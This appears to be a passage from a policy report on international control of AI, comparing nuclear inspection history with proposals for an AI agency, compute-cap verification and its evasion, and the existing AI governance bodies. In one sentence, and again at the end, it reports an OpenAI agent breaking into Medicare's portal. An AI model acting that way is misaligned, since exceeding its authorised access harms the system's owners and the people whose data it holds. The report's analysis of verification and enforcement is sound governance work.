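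The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must also report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces and soil, where tiny particles can reveal past enrichment. About 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline it.

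In North Korea, inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium production but could not stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 their samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. An agreement with the United States froze the declared plutonium plants from 1994 until 2002, with inspectors watching. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. China, its neighbour and main trading partner, would not support sanctions severe enough to threaten the regime.

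South Africa is the best example of what inspection can do after a government has decided to disarm. It built six bombs in secret, dismantled them as the Cold War and its own conflicts with neighbours were ending, and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors went through years of production records and found no sign that it had kept back any material. Their work gave other countries a reason to believe that South Africa had disarmed, though they had not persuaded it to do so.

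Iran has tested every stage of the nuclear inspection system. An opposition group revealed its secret enrichment plant in 2002, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred it to the Security Council in 2006. A 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67% and allowed very close inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed the limits. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, according to the agency report published by Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The inspectors had left by the end of June.

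Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. Iran had also just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. A new inspection agreement, signed in Cairo in September 2025, lasted ten weeks before Iran cancelled it, and a second war began in February 2026.

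The board referred Iran to the Security Council again in September 2026. In its November report, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Libnanews points out that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

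The attacks may have made governments elsewhere less willing to reveal information to inspectors. Those governments now have a recent example of what Soviet officials feared in 1946, whether or not the attackers used anything inspectors had learned.

Iran also shows that states may refuse to apply a measure they cannot veto. The 2015 agreement let any participant restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in September 2025. Russia and China declared the sanctions invalid and said they would not apply them. A year later they also opposed putting Iran on the Council's agenda, but 11 members outvoted them.

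Meanwhile, the treaty's members have found it increasingly hard to agree. Their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document, and the last success was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Negotiators had already removed from the draft a reference to Iran's non-compliance, all concern about North Korea's programme and a call for new arms talks between the United States and Russia. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran, while Jiji Press reports differences over disarmament. Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy (RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026)), and it was right in the narrow sense that the treaty remains legally in force. But the states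 without nuclear weapons have waited since 1970 for the others to disarm, and they have little reason to accept stricter inspections in the meantime.

### How much of the record belongs to inspection

Inspectors deserve at most part of the credit for the gap between Kennedy's 15 or 20 nuclear powers and the actual nine. Most members of the treaty never wanted a bomb or could not have built one, so their clean reports are little evidence that inspection works. Several that could have built one, including West Germany and Japan, had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan took steps towards a weapon in the 1970s, but backed down when the United States threatened to withdraw support. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions and secret talks with Washington and London. Fear of retaliation, and perhaps moral revulsion, has done more than the IAEA to prevent the use of nuclear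 weapons in war since 1945.

Inspection had the narrower effect of making declared plants a poor source of bomb material. States that wanted to cheat were pushed into building secret plants, which were more expensive and more likely to be exposed. Inspectors found that North Korea's declaration was false, and their work in South Africa made that country's true declaration believable. Inspection also reassured neighbours who might otherwise have started programmes, although nobody can measure how many would have.

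In each hard case, what happened after the alarm was raised depended on the great powers. They defeated Iraq, disagreed over North Korea and bombed Iran. A world authority with its own forces might have acted more consistently. But the Baruch Plan would not have created one, since it would have relied on the same national armies to carry out its "swift and sure" punishment.

### Where AI differs from uranium

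People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean inspection, though some of the older arguments for ownership have also returned. How far either approach applies to AI depends on what there is to control. Several of the contrasts below come from Zaidi and Dafoe.

| | Nuclear material | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments, in the early decades | Mainly private companies |
| Scarce input | Uranium, which has no natural substitute | Advanced chips, though better methods reduce the number needed |
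| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A trained model can be copied at almost no cost |
| Measurement | Inspectors can weigh it and detect its radiation | The size of a model does not show what it can do |
| Danger threshold | A known quantity in kilograms | No agreed quantity or test score |
| Civilian use | Very limited in 1946 | Already spread through the economy |
| Military value | Levels off once a state can be sure of retaliating | No obvious limit |
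| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Disputed, and partly theoretical |

For inspection, the most important difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. Nuclear accounting can reveal a theft because the stolen material is missing from the plant. If someone steals a model by copying it, the original stays where it was and the accounts still balance. Inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods, but training keeps needing less computing power, as if each bomb needed less uranium every year.

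International ownership would also be harder to establish than in 1946. The Atomic Development Authority would have taken over a few government plants and an industry that hardly existed. An AI authority like it would have to take over some of the world's most valuable companies, along with products that hospitals, banks and armies already use. Governments could limit the takeover to the largest training projects, much as the 1946 plan left small reactors in national hands. They would then have to keep redrawing the boundary, because today's largest project will be ordinary in a few years.

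Some differences make AI easier to control than nuclear weapons were. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and had fewer directly opposed interests, although the second point looks weaker since the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. Because private companies develop AI, thousands of employees and customers see some of what a laboratory is doing, which was not true of Stalin's bomb project. No state has a monopoly on frontier AI as complete as the American monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946. The United States leads, but China also has capable laboratories, so each would have something to give up.

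## What an international AI agency could inspect and enforce

An international AI agency could do anything from publishing standards to switching off a data centre. The proposals circulating in late 2026 covered most of that range. No government backed the strongest proposal, while 22 national and European leaders backed the weakest.

### The call of September 2026 and its follow-up

Leaders including the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. It calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also calls for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Finally, it asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards,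 enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

"Enable verification" could mean a corps of inspectors, or only a common method for national testers. The text provides for convening states, but it includes no penalties and does not define a threshold. A standing duty to meet would still save time in an emergency, because governments would not first have to argue about whether to meet.

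The signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, nor did Britain, France, India or Japan. The group still had some leverage, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Singapore hosts data centres full of American chips. The text does not commit either country to using that leverage.

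French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, according to RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). He argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles, which is a firmer sanction than anything in the September text.

The closest thing to a follow-up came in Barbados on 23 November, when Guterres called on states to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it in place by the following year, according to The Brussels Times. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* lists independent evaluation and oversight of frontier models among the framework's contents. But Mediafax reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework as a way to help each country develop its own mechanisms.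 This is close to the September demand for coordinated standards and well short of a new institution. Guterres was also due to leave office at the end of December, so the timetable depended on his successor, whom he said he would advise to pay special attention to AI.

### Chip imports as the price of refusing inspection

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a stronger agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted publicly in 2025). His International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Enforcement would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the latest AI chips to any country whose oversight system the agency had not certified.

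Belfield's plan resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, but their organisation would audit governments, whereas his could eventually inspect companies' data centres itself. His penalty is also easier to apply than a ban on goods made with AI, because chips are physical objects with a known maker.

Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of the national testing institutes. At first it would do little more than check that companies had published the safety policies they promised, and inspections would come last. He notes that the IAEA agreed on its model for inspections thirteen years after its founding. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would agree on its own model in 2040.

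Chip controls could start sooner. Each chip would get a unique number, and a register would record every transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough for a basic register. Random audits would test the records, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it. Belfield thinks only five chip-producing economies would need to actively take part in the agreement: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not escape the controls by stockpiling them.

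Belfield expected the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the existing export controls and Western fear of espionage. But an agency that never inspects Chinese laboratories cannot reassure anyone about Chinese AI, and Beijing might see the certificate as another form of the export ban. Belfield argued that the existing controls cut China off whatever it does, while a certificate would offer it a way to regain access. That is an advantage if the members would honour the certificate, but China would have good reason to doubt that they would while Washington was using chip licences mainly to stay ahead.

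### A draft treaty to prohibit superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed design for an agency with real power. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believe that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligent AI that would not threaten human survival. Their treaty would stop anyone from trying to build one, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing models.

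Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the draft limits the number of calculations instead.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, using only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars |
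| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues set their upper limit at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded their limit by mid-2025. They chose a low figure because they think a limit set too high could be fatal, while one set too low would only be expensive. Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four cap training, at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. This thousandfold range suggests how little anyone knows about where the danger starts.

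An Executive Council would run the treaty, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. New decisions would need the consent of both, and either could veto the technical body that does the daily work. The head of that body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

This would not be a single authority over every state, because it could not bind either of its founders, but it would come close to being one for all the others. Other states could join the Council only with its approval, and those that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring nearly all other states into the treaty. They accept that neither founder currently wants such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages.

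| Design | What the agency could examine | What could follow a violation |
|---|---|---|
| September call | Unspecified "verification" | A meeting of states |
| Barbados framework | Frontier models, through independent evaluators | No penalty reported |
| Belfield's agency | Company documents, later data centres | Loss of chip imports |
| MIRI draft treaty | Chip factories, large clusters, training code and data, researchers | Orders to pause, shutdown of chips, sanctions, disruption by member states |

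### Verifying the limits, step by step

Enforcing any limit on training requires knowing where the chips are and how they are used. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign and research group, examined which parts of that task are technically possible. They left out law and politics, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

**Counting new chips** is the easiest part of inspection. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and all of them depend on a few equipment suppliers. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. But China has a growing chip industry of its own, and inspectors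 could enter its factories only if China agreed.

**Finding existing chips** is harder. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't always show which building it is in, and the large data centres Epoch had identified held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

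**Declaring data centres** would narrow the gap. The MIRI draft gives each state 120 days to list its clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. After that, the state must update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are.

Other states would then compare the declarations with satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. This is one study with very few small sites, and intelligence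 agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide the sites in his sample. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

**Checking workloads** means telling prohibited training from permitted use. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so slow cables between machines can prevent training while still allowing use. Inspectors can also measure power and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work and check that the results match. If doubts remain, they can demand that the operator switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough for chips in monitored facilities, because it is easy to confirm that a machine has no power.

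Doing the same remotely is not yet possible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure against a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress in the year after that estimate. A simpler technique could help inspectors check where a chip is. They send it a coded message and time the response. Since no signal travels faster than light, a response within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away, as long as nobody has copied its secret key to another machine.

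Checks on training also miss much of what finished models do. The OpenAI agent that broke into Medicare's portal ran on an existing model, so a cap on new training would not have stopped it. Scher and colleagues concede that checking for dangerous use of an existing model is much harder than checking for the creation of a new one, and would get even harder if models improved before a treaty took effect.

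The need to protect secrets limits what an international agency could inspect. American and Chinese inspectors would be examining training code from each other's countries. The draft treaty allows supervised access with a log of who saw what, and bars inspectors from taking away any storage device. Sensitive sites, such as military ones, could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but a government planning to cheat would naturally choose such a site. Companies may also object. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets.

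**Whistleblowers and intelligence** have to cover what instruments miss, especially research, which can proceed without large, visible facilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if an agreement limits only computing power, AI can still progress through better data and algorithms. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a small secret project has few employees who might talk. Talking is also more dangerous in some countries than in others, so China would probably learn more from American whistleblowers than the United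 States would from Chinese ones.

### How quickly a training limit loses its grip

The number of chips that a training run needs follows from one formula:

chips = operations ÷ (speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

An H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, it does about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, therefore needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days. They would draw roughly 3 megawatts, which is too little for satellites to find the run reliably.

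Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued and chips did not improve, the equivalent run would shrink as follows.

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 970 |
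| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 320 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 110 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 12 |

To keep control over the same level of ability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to a ninth of its original value within two years. In the third year, the run would fit in a site of about 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres are above that size, compared with perhaps 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. By the fifth year, the run would need fewer than the 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring under the MIRI draft.

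A cheat could also get by with fewer chips, about 800 today, by spreading the training run over a year instead of 100 days. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can find, could complete 3.4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, 34 times the limit in the draft treaty. Satellites alone therefore could not enforce that limit. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on counting chips, and to assume that the million or so missing chips were not held by anyone who would break the treaty.

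The table may exaggerate the problem. A secret project can benefit from better methods only if it knows them, and it would need skilled staff as well as chips. A model trained on its 320 chips two years from now would match today's 10^25-operation models, which would by then be behind the frontier. On the other hand, newer chips do more work with the same electricity, and progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for training sevenfold.

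The main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research is to stop this erosion. A limit on computation might last for decades if the restrictions worked, but would last only a few years if they didn't. How long the whole treaty lasts therefore depends on the research restrictions, which inspectors would find hardest to check.

### From a detected violation to a response

Suppose inspectors at a declared data centre notice power use that looks like prohibited training. The operator claims to be running a weather simulation but won't let the inspectors rerun it. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse detection but don't say who would respond or how.

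The institution in the September call could convene a meeting. Belfield's agency could withdraw the country's certificate, and members would then stop selling chips to that country. This would hurt a country that hoped to build an AI industry over ten years, but it would do little about the suspicious training run, since the installed chips would keep working and the run might finish in 100 days.

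Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could order a pause. If the operator ignored the order, members could try diplomacy and sanctions, then other ways to disrupt the project. The draft calls for gathering chips in known places, partly so that other states can disable them. Such enforcement would probably work against a small or middle-sized country if the United States and China agreed, because few governments could withstand both, and the two could do it without a world authority.

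Enforcement would be much harder if the violator were the United States. As a Council member, it could veto the technical body's decisions and refuse to consent to new ones. The Council also approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspicious sites), so a founder might also be able to block a search of its own territory. Under Belfield's scheme, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to cut off a country that helps defend them and whose companies design most of the chips. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, but this would cause a serious quarrel with its most powerful ally. The European Union could fine American companies or restrict their models, but that might not stop a government project.

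China would have the same veto on the Council. It already lives with restrictions on advanced chips and makes some of its own, so the threat of losing imports would affect it less than most countries. The United States would be left with sanctions, sabotage or force, and China could retaliate against each.

In both cases the decision would pass from the agency to the other great power, which could tolerate the violation, leave the treaty and join the race, or attack the project, as in the MAIM standoff. The agency's evidence might persuade allies and make a false accusation less likely, but the agency could not supply the means to act. Scher and colleagues admit that world leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

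An open violation would also leave very little time to respond. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete 10^25 operations in three days and 10^26 in about a month. In 1946, Baruch had thought a year's warning too short. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

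Removing the great powers' vetoes would not solve this, just as it would not have given Baruch's proposed authority the force to act. A central power could do more if it had some physical control before the dispute began.

Belfield describes a chip with a component that needs regular signed permission to keep working. The MIRI draft would let the Council disable chips remotely, but if that required a joint decision, the violator could block it. A licence that expired unless both powers renewed it would let either power stop the other's chips by not renewing it. The rule that restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 worked similarly.

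Each government would be able to switch off machines that the other's banks and hospitals relied on, and might be tempted to do so in a crisis over Taiwan. Each would also have years of physical access to the chips in which to look for a way round the lock, and the secure hardware needed does not yet exist. Neither government seems likely to accept this for all its chips. They might accept it for a few large training centres, where a shutdown would delay a new model without closing a hospital.

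## Whether international tasks should sit in one body or several

Governments that cannot compel the United States or China can still choose whether one organisation or several should handle the work they agree to share. By late 2026 they had divided it, largely without a plan. At least half a dozen international bodies dealt with AI, and none had authority over the rest.

### What trade, climate and arms treaties suggest

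Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of other international agreements to weigh six considerations. Political power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of combining strict rules with wide membership count against it. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either arrangement.

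The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how much political power a central body can have. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable central body. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly thirty years to agree on an amendment to correct this, and the UN Environment Programme had no authority to step in. But the WTO's power depended partly on its member states. Cihon and colleagues concede that it had American support and may simply have expressed the power of states. In December 2019 its appeals body lost the ability to hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

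The argument from efficiency applies even if the central body has no power. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings, reporting requirements and secretariats to fund. Rich states can send someone to every meeting, but poor states and campaign groups often cannot. Separate AI bodies also have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

Large negotiations are slow. It took 19 countries eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. At the historical rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of AI ability would fall about 4,000-fold in 91 months. A limit on training computation proposed at the start of such a round would be useless by the end.

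A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to win over only one institution, and critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. A central body can also struggle to adapt, as the International Labour Organization did when it tried to reform its own procedures in the 1990s. Cihon and colleagues add that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, although a single failure can still leave a gap if each body has a different job. They also point out that good design can reduce brittleness, for example by making rules expire unless members renew them.

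Fourth, strict rules deter states from joining. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues expect a central AI body either to restrict its membership or to "lose its teeth". Splitting a subject into smaller treaties may help, because a great power that rejects the whole package might still accept one part.

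Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body seems likely to give the desired answer. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted attempts by the UN's trade and development conference to deal with it, pushed it towards a specialised UN agency and then moved it to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most successful examples, but weaker players can benefit too. Campaigners and sympathetic states frustrated by slow talks on landmines moved to a new forum, which produced the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons. In AI, Canada and France proposed an international expert panel in 2018, and after the United States rejected it at the G7, negotiations moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. A central body would prevent forum shopping only if dissatisfied states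 could not set up a rival.

The history of trade supports both sides on policy coordination. The 1947 trade agreement and many later ones eventually came together in the WTO, so separate arrangements can merge without anyone planning it from the start, though this took decades. Governments had designed a full trade organisation in 1948, but it never came into being because the US Congress did not approve it, while the looser 1947 agreement survived.

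Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to.

### Arguments for keeping several bodies

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a regime complex for AI, meaning several overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, the G20 and networks of cities. The paper identifies four jobs for AI governance: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security.

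It gives three reasons for dividing international tasks among several bodies. First, the work has to advance in several areas at once, and different institutions suit different jobs. Second, membership can vary, so that a scientific body includes everyone while a security agreement includes only the states that matter most to it. Third, governments can start with non-binding principles instead of waiting years for a treaty.

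The Carnegie Endowment also acknowledges two drawbacks of having several bodies. Without anyone to direct the work, they may duplicate some tasks and neglect others, which makes it harder to hold governments accountable. Dissatisfied states can also create rival institutions, especially when they are strategic adversaries. As remedies, it proposes shared principles and wide participation on some issues. These are probably too weak to solve the second problem, since China and the United States can endorse the same principles and still build separate institutions.

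Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, go further and call consolidation premature. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails, and argue that overlapping bodies would provide similar backup. These bodies would also create natural experiments, in which some efforts succeed and others fail. They note that the internet's technical systems are run with little government involvement by a loose group of organisations, including ICANN, which manages domain names.

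The comparison with the internet is only partly convincing. Internet traffic can be rerouted because every network follows the same protocols, whereas a country that receives a warning about a model does not have to act on it. ICANN shows that a single body can be useful for a narrow task, because web addresses would stop working reliably if rival organisations assigned the same name to different owners. Kerry and colleagues themselves note that AI raises far more policy questions than domain names do, and that the internet's engineers had to add security later.

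### Ostrom's conditions for polycentric governance

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom provided much of the evidence for polycentric governance, in which many bodies make decisions with some independence from one another. In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied American police forces and found that the right size depended on the task. Small and medium-sized departments generally served residents at least as well as large ones, but some support services, such as crime laboratories, worked better on a larger scale.

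In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that local users had managed themselves, some for centuries. She identified eight features of the arrangements that lasted, but advanced AI has only some of them.

| Ostrom's condition | Does it hold for advanced AI in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly for frontier training, hardly at all for models anyone can download |
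| Rules that suit local circumstances | Largely, since each country writes its own |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Rarely, since most countries have no say over American or Chinese laboratories |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Rarely, since outside testers usually need the developer's consent |
| Penalties that start small and increase | In some national laws, but not between states |
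| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Not between the leading powers |
| Outside authorities let users organise themselves | Yes for states, which have no authority above them |
| Smaller bodies nested within larger ones | Partly, as in the European Union |

The users Ostrom studied also tended to live near one another and expected their children to use the same pasture or canal, which gave them strong reasons to keep cooperating. Overfishing usually showed up in smaller catches, so a village had time to change its rules. Countries can learn in the same way from a biased hiring program or a faulty diagnostic tool. They could not learn much by experimenting with rules for a model that might cause a global catastrophe, because a single failed experiment could cause one.

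Ostrom later applied her ideas to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and states should act without waiting for a global treaty. She recognised that polluters might move to places with weaker rules. AI developers might do the same, and having more centres of decision does not solve that problem.

### The bodies that exist

**The UN scientific panel** assesses evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects for all member states. Its members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It released its first report on 1 July 2026. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the report's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Policymakers need evidence, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.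 Bengio said in the press release that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him at length.

The panel's next annual report is due by May 2027, and it plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues between reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* identifies a tension in the panel's work between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be credible.

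**The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** gives governments, companies, researchers and campaigners a place to discuss such findings. It is open to every UN member but cannot make binding rules. At its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a scheme for environmental transparency and a network to help countries build expertise (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The network had 27 centres by November, according to WAM.

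**The Council of Europe's convention on AI** is a binding treaty intended to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and non-members can also join the treaty. The European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed it. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By September 2026, two years after it opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The treaty still needed four more ratifications, including all three from members, because the EU is not a member.

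Portfolio cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Governments that sign it get credit for supporting binding rules before those rules fully apply. Even before then, signatories must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. If the treaty comes into force, a conference of its members will interpret it and monitor how they apply it, but will not be able to impose sanctions. The organisation's latest practical product, adopted in late 2024, is a method for assessing how an AI system might affect people's rights.

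**The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** is China's project. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and the number of signatories later reached 38, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya. No G7 or EU country was among the original 29, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI. It will train people, encourage open-source development, match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. A council of all members will decide by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority of those voting if consensus fails. With 38 members and the minimum attendance of 26, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision.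 Companies may contribute money if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. That condition addresses the risk of corporate capture, but its effect will depend on how strictly the council applies it.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China approved it first, in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia followed. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, though this may refer only to the Russian government's decree. WAICO's main output so far is its founding agreement.

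Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Western governments may see it as a rival forum, but its membership partly overlaps with theirs. Kenya also belongs to the network of national testing institutes and supported the September call for control of frontier AI. Such countries could pass information between the two groups, but they could also come under pressure to choose one.

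**The G7 and G20** are meetings of governments and have no permanent staff or legal powers. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies, and the EU also takes part. Its main contribution is the Hiroshima Process of 2023, which produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' reports on how they follow the code. The G20 includes the G7 countries along with others such as China, Russia, India and Brazil, and endorsed a set of general AI principles in 2019. South Africa created a G20 task force on AI during its presidency in 2025, but the United States boycotted that year's summit.

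### When everyone is in charge

None of these bodies had a duty to tell Australia about the Medicare breach or a right to ask OpenAI about it. By the test Cihon and colleagues proposed, the bodies rarely contradict one another and sometimes cooperate, but they had not filled this gap.

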